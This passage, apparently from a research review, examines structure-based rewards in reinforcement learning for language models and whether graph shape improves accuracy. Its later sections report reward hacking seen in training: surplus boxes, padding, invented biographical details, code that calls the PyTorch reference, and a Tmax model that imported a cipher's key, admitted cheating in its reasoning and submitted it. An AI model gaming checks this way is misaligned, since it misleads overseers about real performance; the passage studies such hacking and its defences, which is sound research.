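SARL had the highest average, but each result comes from a single run and all the trained models are within about a percentage point of each other. Combining the shape reward with a reward for correct answers was no better than using either alone, except with PPO, where the combination did slightly better (71.06%, compared with 70.38% for SARL and 70.18% for correct answers). Under GRPO, rewarding only $C$ gave an average of 71.97%, and rewarding only $L$ gave 70.96%.

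The developers also trained the model on open-ended requests, such as creative writing and planning. Its score on WildBench, where a language model acts as judge, rose from 29.91 to 39.01 with GRPO, while EMPO left it almost unchanged at 29.20. The gain from GRPO was 9.1 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Better reasoning or finished answers?

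SARL's gains in mathematics may come partly from teaching the model to finish within the token limit. Before training, the model's AIME25 responses averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the training limit of 8,192, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The paper doesn't report how many were cut off or how the reward scores them. If an unfinished response scores 0, the reward directly favours finishing.

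The published scores are consistent with this. The untrained model averaged about 21 steps on AIME25, which would give about five clusters. Even a plain chain of five clusters scores 0.33, but a large sample of the model's responses averaged only 0.164. Many responses must have scored much less than a chain, as unfinished ones would if they counted as 0.

In another test, the developers sampled 256 responses to each of the 30 AIME25 problems and picked the one with the highest structure score. For the untrained model, the chosen response was correct on 50% of problems. Only those problems had any correct responses, so the method chose a correct response whenever there was one. Shape alone is unlikely to identify correct answers so well. A simpler explanation is that most finished responses were correct and the unfinished ones scored 0. After SARL training, the chosen response was correct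 on 60% of problems, although 80% had at least one correct response.

All the GRPO methods shortened the AIME25 responses to between 6,478 and 6,985 tokens, which may be why such different rewards produced similar gains. SARL also helped Llama 3.2 3B, which doesn't write a long thinking section, much less. Its MATH500 score rose only from 39.43% to 39.75%, compared with 45.10% when training rewarded correct answers. But Llama is also weaker at mathematics, so the difference may have other causes.

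The paper includes no run where the only reward is for finishing within the limit. It describes an existing method that rewards format and length, but leaves it out of the mathematics comparison.

### GoT-R1 and a reward for parsimony

*GoT-R1* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to replace long explanations with short reasoning graphs. The reward combines scores for the answer, the format and the graph, and subtracts a penalty for length. The graph score favours branching, moderate numbers of nodes and edges, and text that a program can parse. The table shows how accuracy on GSM8K, a school-level mathematics benchmark, changed with each added part.

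| Training of Qwen3-4B | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 93.78% |
| SFT on graphs | 93.71% |
| With the answer reward | 94.31% |
| With the graph reward | 94.31% |
| With the length penalty | 95.07% |

The graph reward did not change accuracy. The length penalty raised it by 0.76 percentage points, or ten more correct answers out of 1,319 questions. Li and colleagues credit the graph reward with keeping the graphs well formed, but this comparison measures only accuracy.

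The 8-billion-parameter GoT-R1 answered 28 more GSM8K questions correctly than Qwen3-8B. Here too, finishing more answers could account for more than half of the gain, because Qwen3-8B ran out of space on 17 questions that GoT-R1 finished.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check claims against several documents. The model lists pieces of evidence and then derives intermediate conclusions and a verdict from them. Despite the title, the method borrows only the graph notation of causal models and doesn't test causes. Its structure reward is

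$$R_s=\gamma\tanh\left(\frac{|U|-|V|}{\delta}\right)$$

$U$ is the set of evidence nodes, $V$ is the set of conclusions, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the scale. The reward favours many pieces of evidence and few conclusions, and it does not depend on the edges. A separate length reward penalises reasoning outside a typical range.

Removing the structure reward lowered accuracy from 75.44% to 74.27%, while removing the length reward instead lowered it to 64.33%. When Bu and colleagues raised the structure reward's weight to 1.0, accuracy fell to 69.59%, below the 73.33% from SFT alone. Giving shape too much influence also made answers worse in PASC-GRPO without stratified clipping.

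### Does good structure cause correct answers?

Several studies have found that the structure of a model's reasoning is related to its accuracy. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had ten models write 16 solutions to each problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each solution into a graph and marked the steps that the model had abandoned. Among solutions to the same problem, those with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often correct. This held for all ten models in both mathematics and science.

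Comparing solutions to the same problem rules out problem difficulty as the reason that solutions with more dead ends have more errors. But a model that misreads a problem may both reach more dead ends and get the answer wrong, so the dead ends may not cause the errors.

Feng and colleagues therefore tried two interventions. First, they generated 64 solutions and chose the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on AIME25 by up to 10%. They count this as causal evidence, but selecting solutions with any good predictor of correctness would also raise accuracy. The second intervention, removing failed branches from incorrect solutions, is more convincing. It raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that a failed attempt misleads the model later on.

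This supports rewards that discourage dead ends, such as the useful share in PASC-GRPO, but it provides little evidence about small-world structure. The edit also removed misleading text, so the harm may have come from the content of the failed branches rather than the shape they gave the graph.

Researchers also disagree about which shapes indicate good reasoning. *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (2026) found that reasoning with more persistent loops was more often correct. A predictor based on these loops had a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) found that loops predicted accuracy less well than the amount of exploration did, and that successful final paths were usually simpler. These studies build their graphs differently, so a result for one kind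 of graph may not apply to another.

A graph's shape can cause a correct answer only if the model also uses the graph. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues tested this in *Breaking the Chain* (2026) by editing intermediate structures, such as checklists and program traces, and then asking 12 models for a new answer. On a fact-checking task, the models' original answers matched their own checklists in 72% of cases on average, but answers matched both before and after an edit in only 49%. The mismatch largely disappeared when an external tool calculated the answer from the structure, as the solver does in GRAIN.

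Senatorov and colleagues ran a similar test on their graph-trained models. On the MATH benchmark, the share of cases in which the answer matched the graph both before and after an edit rose from 21.4% after SFT to 40.2% after reinforcement learning. The reward for this test included a term for agreement between the graph and the answer, so the gain doesn't come from rewarding shape alone.

The share was zero on another benchmark, a version of GSM8K in which Senatorov and colleagues had redefined the arithmetic operators so that memorised answers would be wrong. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct result for 44.3% of problems, but its stated answers were correct for only 0.2%. In 42% of cases, it gave the answer to the original problem instead.

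Requiring a graph can also reduce accuracy. On MATH, Senatorov and colleagues' four models averaged 19% with graph-based reinforcement learning and 61% with ordinary GRPO and free-form reasoning. The researchers suspect that free-form reasoning benefits from memorised solutions, but don't show that this explains the whole gap.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) offers some evidence that simple probes could recover a graph of dependencies between reasoning steps from a model's internal activations, and that strengthening this structure could improve the model's later behaviour. The rewards above score written text, whose structure may not match the internal graph.

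The ablations support the claim that rewarding structure can shorten reasoning and may add a few points of accuracy when correctness takes priority, but not the broader assumption behind these rewards, that the shape itself helps. Researchers could test that assumption by training one model on the real graph scores and another on scores from randomly rewired graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges. Similar gains from both would be strong evidence against it, as would matching SARL's results with a reward for finishing within the token limit. The case for a causal effect would be much stronger if the real scores still did better with length and completion held equal, and if changing an edge without changing the text also changed the model's answer.

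## How these rewards can be gamed, and the defences

Some loopholes can be identified from a reward's formula alone. Researchers have found others by watching models exploit them during training. Loopholes of the first kind may not affect training, because GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model generates, and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a model may never generate one that exploits the loophole.

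### Loopholes in the formulas

The table gives scores for four useless or evasive outputs in the five-node example, whose reference has five edges. The last column is the average of F1 and a length term, which divides the smaller of the output's and reference's edge counts by the larger. All the figures are calculated from the formulas rather than taken from a trained model.

| Output | Recall | Precision | F1 | Jaccard | Half F1, half length |
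|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 possible directed edges | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Every correct edge, in both directions | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One correct edge | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Five wrong edges | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The graph with all 20 edges has perfect recall. Its F1 and Jaccard scores are much lower, but still higher than those for a single correct edge, so a model that can identify very few correct edges could increase its reward by including every possible edge. This matters less in larger, sparser graphs. With 20 nodes and 25 reference edges, including all 380 possible edges gives an F1 of 0.12.

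Writing edges in both directions is a more realistic way to exploit F1. Suppose a model can see which nodes connect in a five-edge graph but can't read the arrowheads. Guessing each direction gives an expected F1 of 0.50, while writing both directions gives 0.67. Writing both also scores higher on Jaccard (0.50, against about 0.37 for guessing). Guessing scores higher on exact match, because it has a 1 in 32 chance of getting every direction right, while the two-way graph can never match.

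The length term gives five wrong edges a higher score than one correct edge, because five is the right number. SpatialThinker's count reward has the same weakness. An output with the right numbers of objects and relations earns 0.3 out of 1 even if every relation and the final answer are wrong.

Weighted sums can also reward outputs with no correct edges. Circuit-Think gives 0.2 for format and up to 0.2 for agreement between the reasoning and the netlist. A model that lists only wrong connections and copies them exactly into a well-formed netlist therefore earns 0.4. A well-formed netlist with an F1 of 0.4 would earn the same total if its reasoning earned nothing and its agreement score was 0.2 before weighting.

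Rewards based on invariants leave even more room for gaming. There are 15,504 ways to choose five directed edges among five nodes, and 7,104 of them form one connected piece with one loop, as the reference does. A reward based only on the numbers of edges, pieces and loops would give all 7,104 full marks. The misplaced hole in the CAD section is a similar problem.

A known loophole doesn't always cause trouble. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, trained a model to extract relations between people, places and organisations from documents. The reward weights F1 at 0.7, consistency with logical rules at 0.2 and format at 0.1. One rule is that if A is B's spouse, B is A's spouse. An output that relates every entity only to itself earns 0.125, while an empty output earns 0. Sun left this loophole open but saw no increase in rejected relations during training, so the model doesn't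 seem to have used it.

Sun did close another gap in the same reward. Some outputs trigger none of the rules, so their consistency is undefined. Scoring them as 1 would encourage the model to write fewer relations, and scoring them as 0 would encourage it to write more. The program therefore makes the consistency term neutral for these outputs.

### Exploitation observed in training

Over-generation is the best-documented problem. As described earlier, when Batra and colleagues added a reward for well-placed boxes, SpatialThinker filled its scene graphs with surplus boxes and became much less accurate. The reward already matched boxes to objects one-to-one, but it averaged the fit over matched pairs only, so it did not penalise surplus boxes. If a random box has a 10% chance of fitting an object well, 20 independent boxes have an 88% chance of including at least one good fit.

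Models also over-generate other kinds of output when extra items carry no penalty. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model names the emotions in a video or recording. The metric ignores synonyms, so extra words could match the reference without lowering the score, and the model began writing long lists of them.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a general study of reward hacking, measured a similar change in prose. A model was trained to write biographies with a reward that combined several scores, including detail and correctness. Without monitoring, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 during training, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model added exact dates, award years and lists of invented examples, and each item counted as another checkable claim. The overall score still looked good, so the problem was visible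 only in the separate scores.

*TRACE* (2026) scores the structure of an argument, such as its claims and evidence. When this score was the only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning shrank to one claim with minimal evidence. After the researchers added a length reward, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was irrelevant to the problem. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced both failures. These experiments were preliminary, and the description gives no rates for either failure.

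Length rewards can also produce filler. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), some models that answer questions about charts padded their answers with blank lines and unrelated characters. This usually happened early in training, and some models never recovered.

Other models settle on a template. In the process-modelling study, a model used one small diagram for nearly every description. Batra and colleagues also saw template-like answers when their rewards became too detailed, along with drops in accuracy partway through training.

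Rewards based on running a program can also be gamed. *Kevin* (2025) trains models to write fast code for graphics processors. The code must match the output of a reference written with the PyTorch library. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference or called it from inside its own program. A stronger 32-billion-parameter model was subtler, rewriting only the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch.

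The *Kevin* project's explanation of reward hacking also applies to graphs. When a task is too hard for the model, the only outputs that earn any reward may be ones that cheat. If one of eight attempts earns 1 by cheating and the rest earn 0, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would give a lone honest success. Starting with a more capable model helps because some honest attempts also succeed.

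Most of these reports are brief remarks about early runs. They show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often, and researchers who found no problem may not have looked for one.

### When many graphs are valid

A rule-based reward can make a model's outputs less varied even if it never rewards a wrong one. Suppose a prompt asks for any connected, undirected graph with five labelled nodes and five edges. There are 222 correct answers, but a model that always writes the same one gets the full reward. Training reinforces the valid graphs that the model already tends to write, which can make it produce the others less often.

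A student project for Stanford's CS224R course tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each prompt set constraints such as the number of edges, the maximum number of neighbours or the absence of triangles, and a program checked the result. For the harder prompts, the table shows the chance that a single attempt succeeds in the first results column and the share of prompts solved at least once in 16 attempts in the second.

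| Prompts and training | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, untrained | 12.5% | 80.0% |
| Training prompts, GRPO | 17.1% | 66.7% |
| Training prompts, GRPO with diversity bonus | 14.6% | 93.3% |
| New prompts, untrained | 7.8% | 75.0% |
| New prompts, GRPO | 10.2% | 50.0% |
| New prompts, GRPO with diversity bonus | 10.7% | 53.1% |

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made single attempts more reliable but solved fewer prompts overall. The diversity bonus reversed this loss on the training prompts but made almost no difference on new ones. The bonus was 0.3 times a graph's average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) from the other well-formed graphs in its group. The last row averages four runs, which varied by about 10 points. There were only eight hard test prompts, so one prompt changes a single run's score by 12.5 points, and even the fall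 from 75% to 50% under ordinary GRPO is a difference of two prompts.

The bonus can also be gamed, partly because the program gives it to any well-formed graph, even one that breaks the constraints. If every graph in a group is wrong, the bonus alone determines which ones training reinforces. Suppose three of four wrong graphs are identical and the fourth shares no edges with them. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct graph among three failures under a pass-or-fail reward. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help here, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

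Second, renaming the nodes can make the same shape look new. Swapping A and E in the five-node example gives a Jaccard distance of 0.75, although the structure hasn't changed. Jaccard distance therefore rewards this trick, although the student argued that it prevents it. Counting isomorphic graphs as the same would fix this. The student used that count for evaluation, where the share of distinct shapes among correct answers to hard training prompts was 93.8% with the bonus and 81.5% with ordinary GRPO. On new prompts, the share was slightly lower with the bonus (82.5% against 85.7%).

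Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety. In the AutoCircuit-RL experiments, the RL-trained model repeated circuits less often than the SFT model did. The reward in those experiments was also based on what a circuit does, so a lack of reference graphs doesn't by itself make a model repetitive.

### Errors in the reference

A model can also earn a higher reward by learning the annotators' mistakes. Suppose the annotators of the five-node example left out the edge D→E. The correct graph then has an F1 of 0.89, while a graph that also omits the edge scores 1. In a group of two correct graphs and two incomplete ones, the correct graphs each get an advantage of −1 and the incomplete ones get 1.

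Annotators' random omissions do less harm than predictable ones, because a model can't learn to anticipate them. If the other four edges are certain, including D→E raises expected F1 only when annotators record that kind of edge more than half the time. Training with F1 therefore teaches a model to leave out true relations that annotators usually skip.

Sun measured this effect by scoring the same predictions against two sets of annotations for 998 documents. The original DocRED annotations list 12,275 relations, and a later revision, Re-DocRED, lists 34,631. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, was trained on other documents annotated in the original style.

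| Training | F1, original annotations | F1, revised annotations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 43.1% | 33.4% |

GRPO's gain disappeared under the revised annotations. The model had made 18% fewer predictions, and about a fifth of the relations it dropped were true but missed by the original annotators. On DWIE, a dataset with nearly complete annotations, GRPO raised F1 from 72.1% to 74.0% with only 1.7% fewer predictions, and both precision and recall rose.

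The two scores use identical predictions, so this is unusually clear evidence that a structural reward can train a model to reproduce gaps in its reference data. But the revision also changed some entities, so missing relations may not explain the whole difference. The DocRED figures come from experiment logs because a hardware failure destroyed the original records.

The same errors can reverse a comparison between methods. Sun had GPT-5.2 revise its own relation lists using either general self-criticism or feedback based on logical rules. With the original annotations, self-criticism scored 32.9% and rule-based feedback scored 29.4%. With the revised annotations, self-criticism scored 27.2% and rule-based feedback scored 29.6%. Self-criticism had deleted 6,942 predictions, of which 14% were correct under the original annotations and 31% under the revised ones.

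Logical rules can reveal some gaps in the annotations before training starts. When Sun applied the rules to the original annotations, 18% of the cases where a rule applied lacked the relation it implied, compared with 3% after the revision. But the rules could derive only 6.8% of the relations that the revision added, so annotations can pass this check and still be incomplete.

Generating the examples avoids most annotation errors. Guo and colleagues built Knossos, a set of synthetic diagrams, with a program that draws each diagram from a known graph, so the reference matches the picture exactly. But synthetic diagrams may differ from real ones, and a model trained on Knossos became worse at recognising nodes in real diagrams.

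Even when the reference is perfect, comparing outputs with it can penalise a valid alternative. The order process without a split gateway behaves exactly like the original but has an edge F1 of only 0.67. Converting equivalent forms to one standard form before scoring fixes known cases like this. For design tasks, where valid alternatives may have nothing in common, the reward needs to check whether the output meets the requirements instead.

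### Defences and what they cost

The table compares eight defences. The first five change the reward itself, while the others check its results in some other way.

| Defence | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| F1 or Jaccard instead of recall | Extra edges at no cost | Penalises true edges missing from the reference |
| One-to-one matching | Repeated credit for the same reference edge | More computation, and lost credit when the matching is wrong |
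| Validity gate | Unparseable text and known tricks | No partial credit for outputs that fail |
| Exact-match term | Settling for near misses | Penalises valid alternatives |
| Structure reward only for correct answers | Tidy graphs with wrong answers | Needs known answers, and gives less feedback on hard prompts |
| Metrics not used in training | Mistaking a higher reward for progress | Extra evaluation, sometimes with another model |
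| Execution or simulation | Graphs that don't work | Computing time and a suitable program |
| Human audit | Tricks that nobody anticipated | Experts' time |

The evidence for penalising extra edges is fairly strong. In the video experiments by Makarov and colleagues, adding precision, F1 and penalty terms to a recall-based reward raised relation precision by 11 points and barely changed recall. They also discarded 17% of their video training frames because these had no annotated relations and would have rewarded empty graphs. *SGG-R3* (2026) uses F1 for object categories to discourage over-prediction.

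A length penalty is a cruder alternative, and its strength depends on the formula. *AffectGPT-RL* proposes three formulas, which give 0.17, 0.50 and 0.70 when the reference has 5 words and the model writes 10. With a strong penalty, extra items greatly reduce the reward even when they are correct.

One-to-one matching isn't enough by itself, as SpatialThinker's collapse showed. It works better when unmatched predictions lower the score, as they do in F1.

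Validity gates work best against tricks that a program can recognise. *Kevin* gives no reward to code that uses any of PyTorch's functional operators, and *Chart-RVR* gives none to outputs with more than five consecutive line breaks. Neither rule stops a model from finding a different trick. *Chart-RVR* also gives partial credit at each of several length thresholds, which encourages the model to lengthen its reasoning gradually instead of padding it.

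A penalty for drifting from the original model may offer some general protection against reward gaming, but the evidence is mixed. For a 3-billion-parameter SpatialThinker, average accuracy on CV-Bench was 73.7% with the penalty and 71.9% without it, though each figure comes from one version of the model. R1-SGG did better without the penalty.

An exact-match term raises the reward for a perfect five-node graph from 1 to 2, while a graph with all 20 edges stays at 0.4. But the term can't help when a group contains no perfect graph, and it magnifies the effect of errors in the reference. If the reference lacks D→E, the correct graph earns 0.89 and the graph missing that edge earns 2. No experiment described here isolates the effect of adding this term to F1.

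Giving the structure reward only for correct answers stops a model from sacrificing accuracy for tidy graphs. SpatialThinker does this directly, and stratified clipping has a similar effect on reasoning graphs. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct graph, as GRAIN's ablation and SpatialThinker's test results showed. The condition also removes the structure reward when every answer in a group is wrong, which is when it might help most.

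*AutoGraph-R1* (2025) trains models to turn text into knowledge graphs, which another system searches to answer questions. When the reward was the final answer's F1, average question-answering scores fell below the untrained model's by 0.45 to 2.25 points for three search methods and rose by about 1.5 points for another. Two rewards that test the graph more directly improved the average for every search method. For one, a language model judges whether the answer can be deduced from the retrieved part of the graph. The other measures how well the graph helps to find the relevant passages. One possible reason for the difference is that the final answer also depends on the model that writes it, so its score is a less direct measure of the graph's quality.

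This project also used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the extracted relations with the source text, as a check that wasn't part of the reward. The F1 from this comparison rose on all four datasets, including from 81.0% to about 95% for a 3-billion-parameter model on one of them. The gains in question answering therefore didn't come from less accurate graphs. Training took about two to nine hours on two H100 processors. The researchers warn that having to search and judge every graph could limit larger runs, and that a graph tuned for one search method may not suit another.

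Some separate checks take almost no extra work. Makarov and colleagues recorded the numbers of predicted objects and relations, the share of invalid relations and two other quantities during training, but gave them no weight in the reward. A sudden rise in the number of objects would have revealed SpatialThinker's problem early. These checks detect gaming but don't prevent it, and they become much less useful if developers start choosing models by them.

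Executing a structure gives stronger evidence that it works. In *DAGGER* (2026), a model writes a mathematics problem as a graph of calculations, and a program runs the graph to get the answer, so a graph that doesn't run can't earn the accuracy reward. However, if the format allows it, a single node containing the answer would also pass. The researchers checked for this kind of collapse and report that it didn't happen.

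Simulation has a different limit in circuit design. Zou and colleagues note that SPICE simulates idealised components and assumes that the netlist is correct. It can't check whether a design uses the right chip or connects a real chip's pins properly. Their program checks electrical rules, pin roles and known circuit patterns instead, but someone has to encode those rules from manufacturers' documents. Designs that pass still go through more software checks and a review by engineers. The researchers used the program's score to guide a model without training it, so the results don't show how easily a model trained on that score with reinforcement learning could game the rules.

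Reading outputs can reveal problems that a score misses. *Tmax* (2026) reports a light check of runs from its 9-billion-parameter model, which works in a computer terminal. The check, made after reinforcement learning, found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model imported a cipher's secret key instead of breaking the cipher, acknowledged in its reasoning that this was cheating, and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it couldn't process a set of documents and wrote the expected results by hand. Both runs scored 0, so neither attempt could be detected from the benchmark result.

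A small audit can miss rare behaviour. If 1% of outputs exploit a loophole, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Reading the highest-scoring outputs is likely to find more exploits, because successful ones tend to score highly, but it would have missed both *Tmax* cases.
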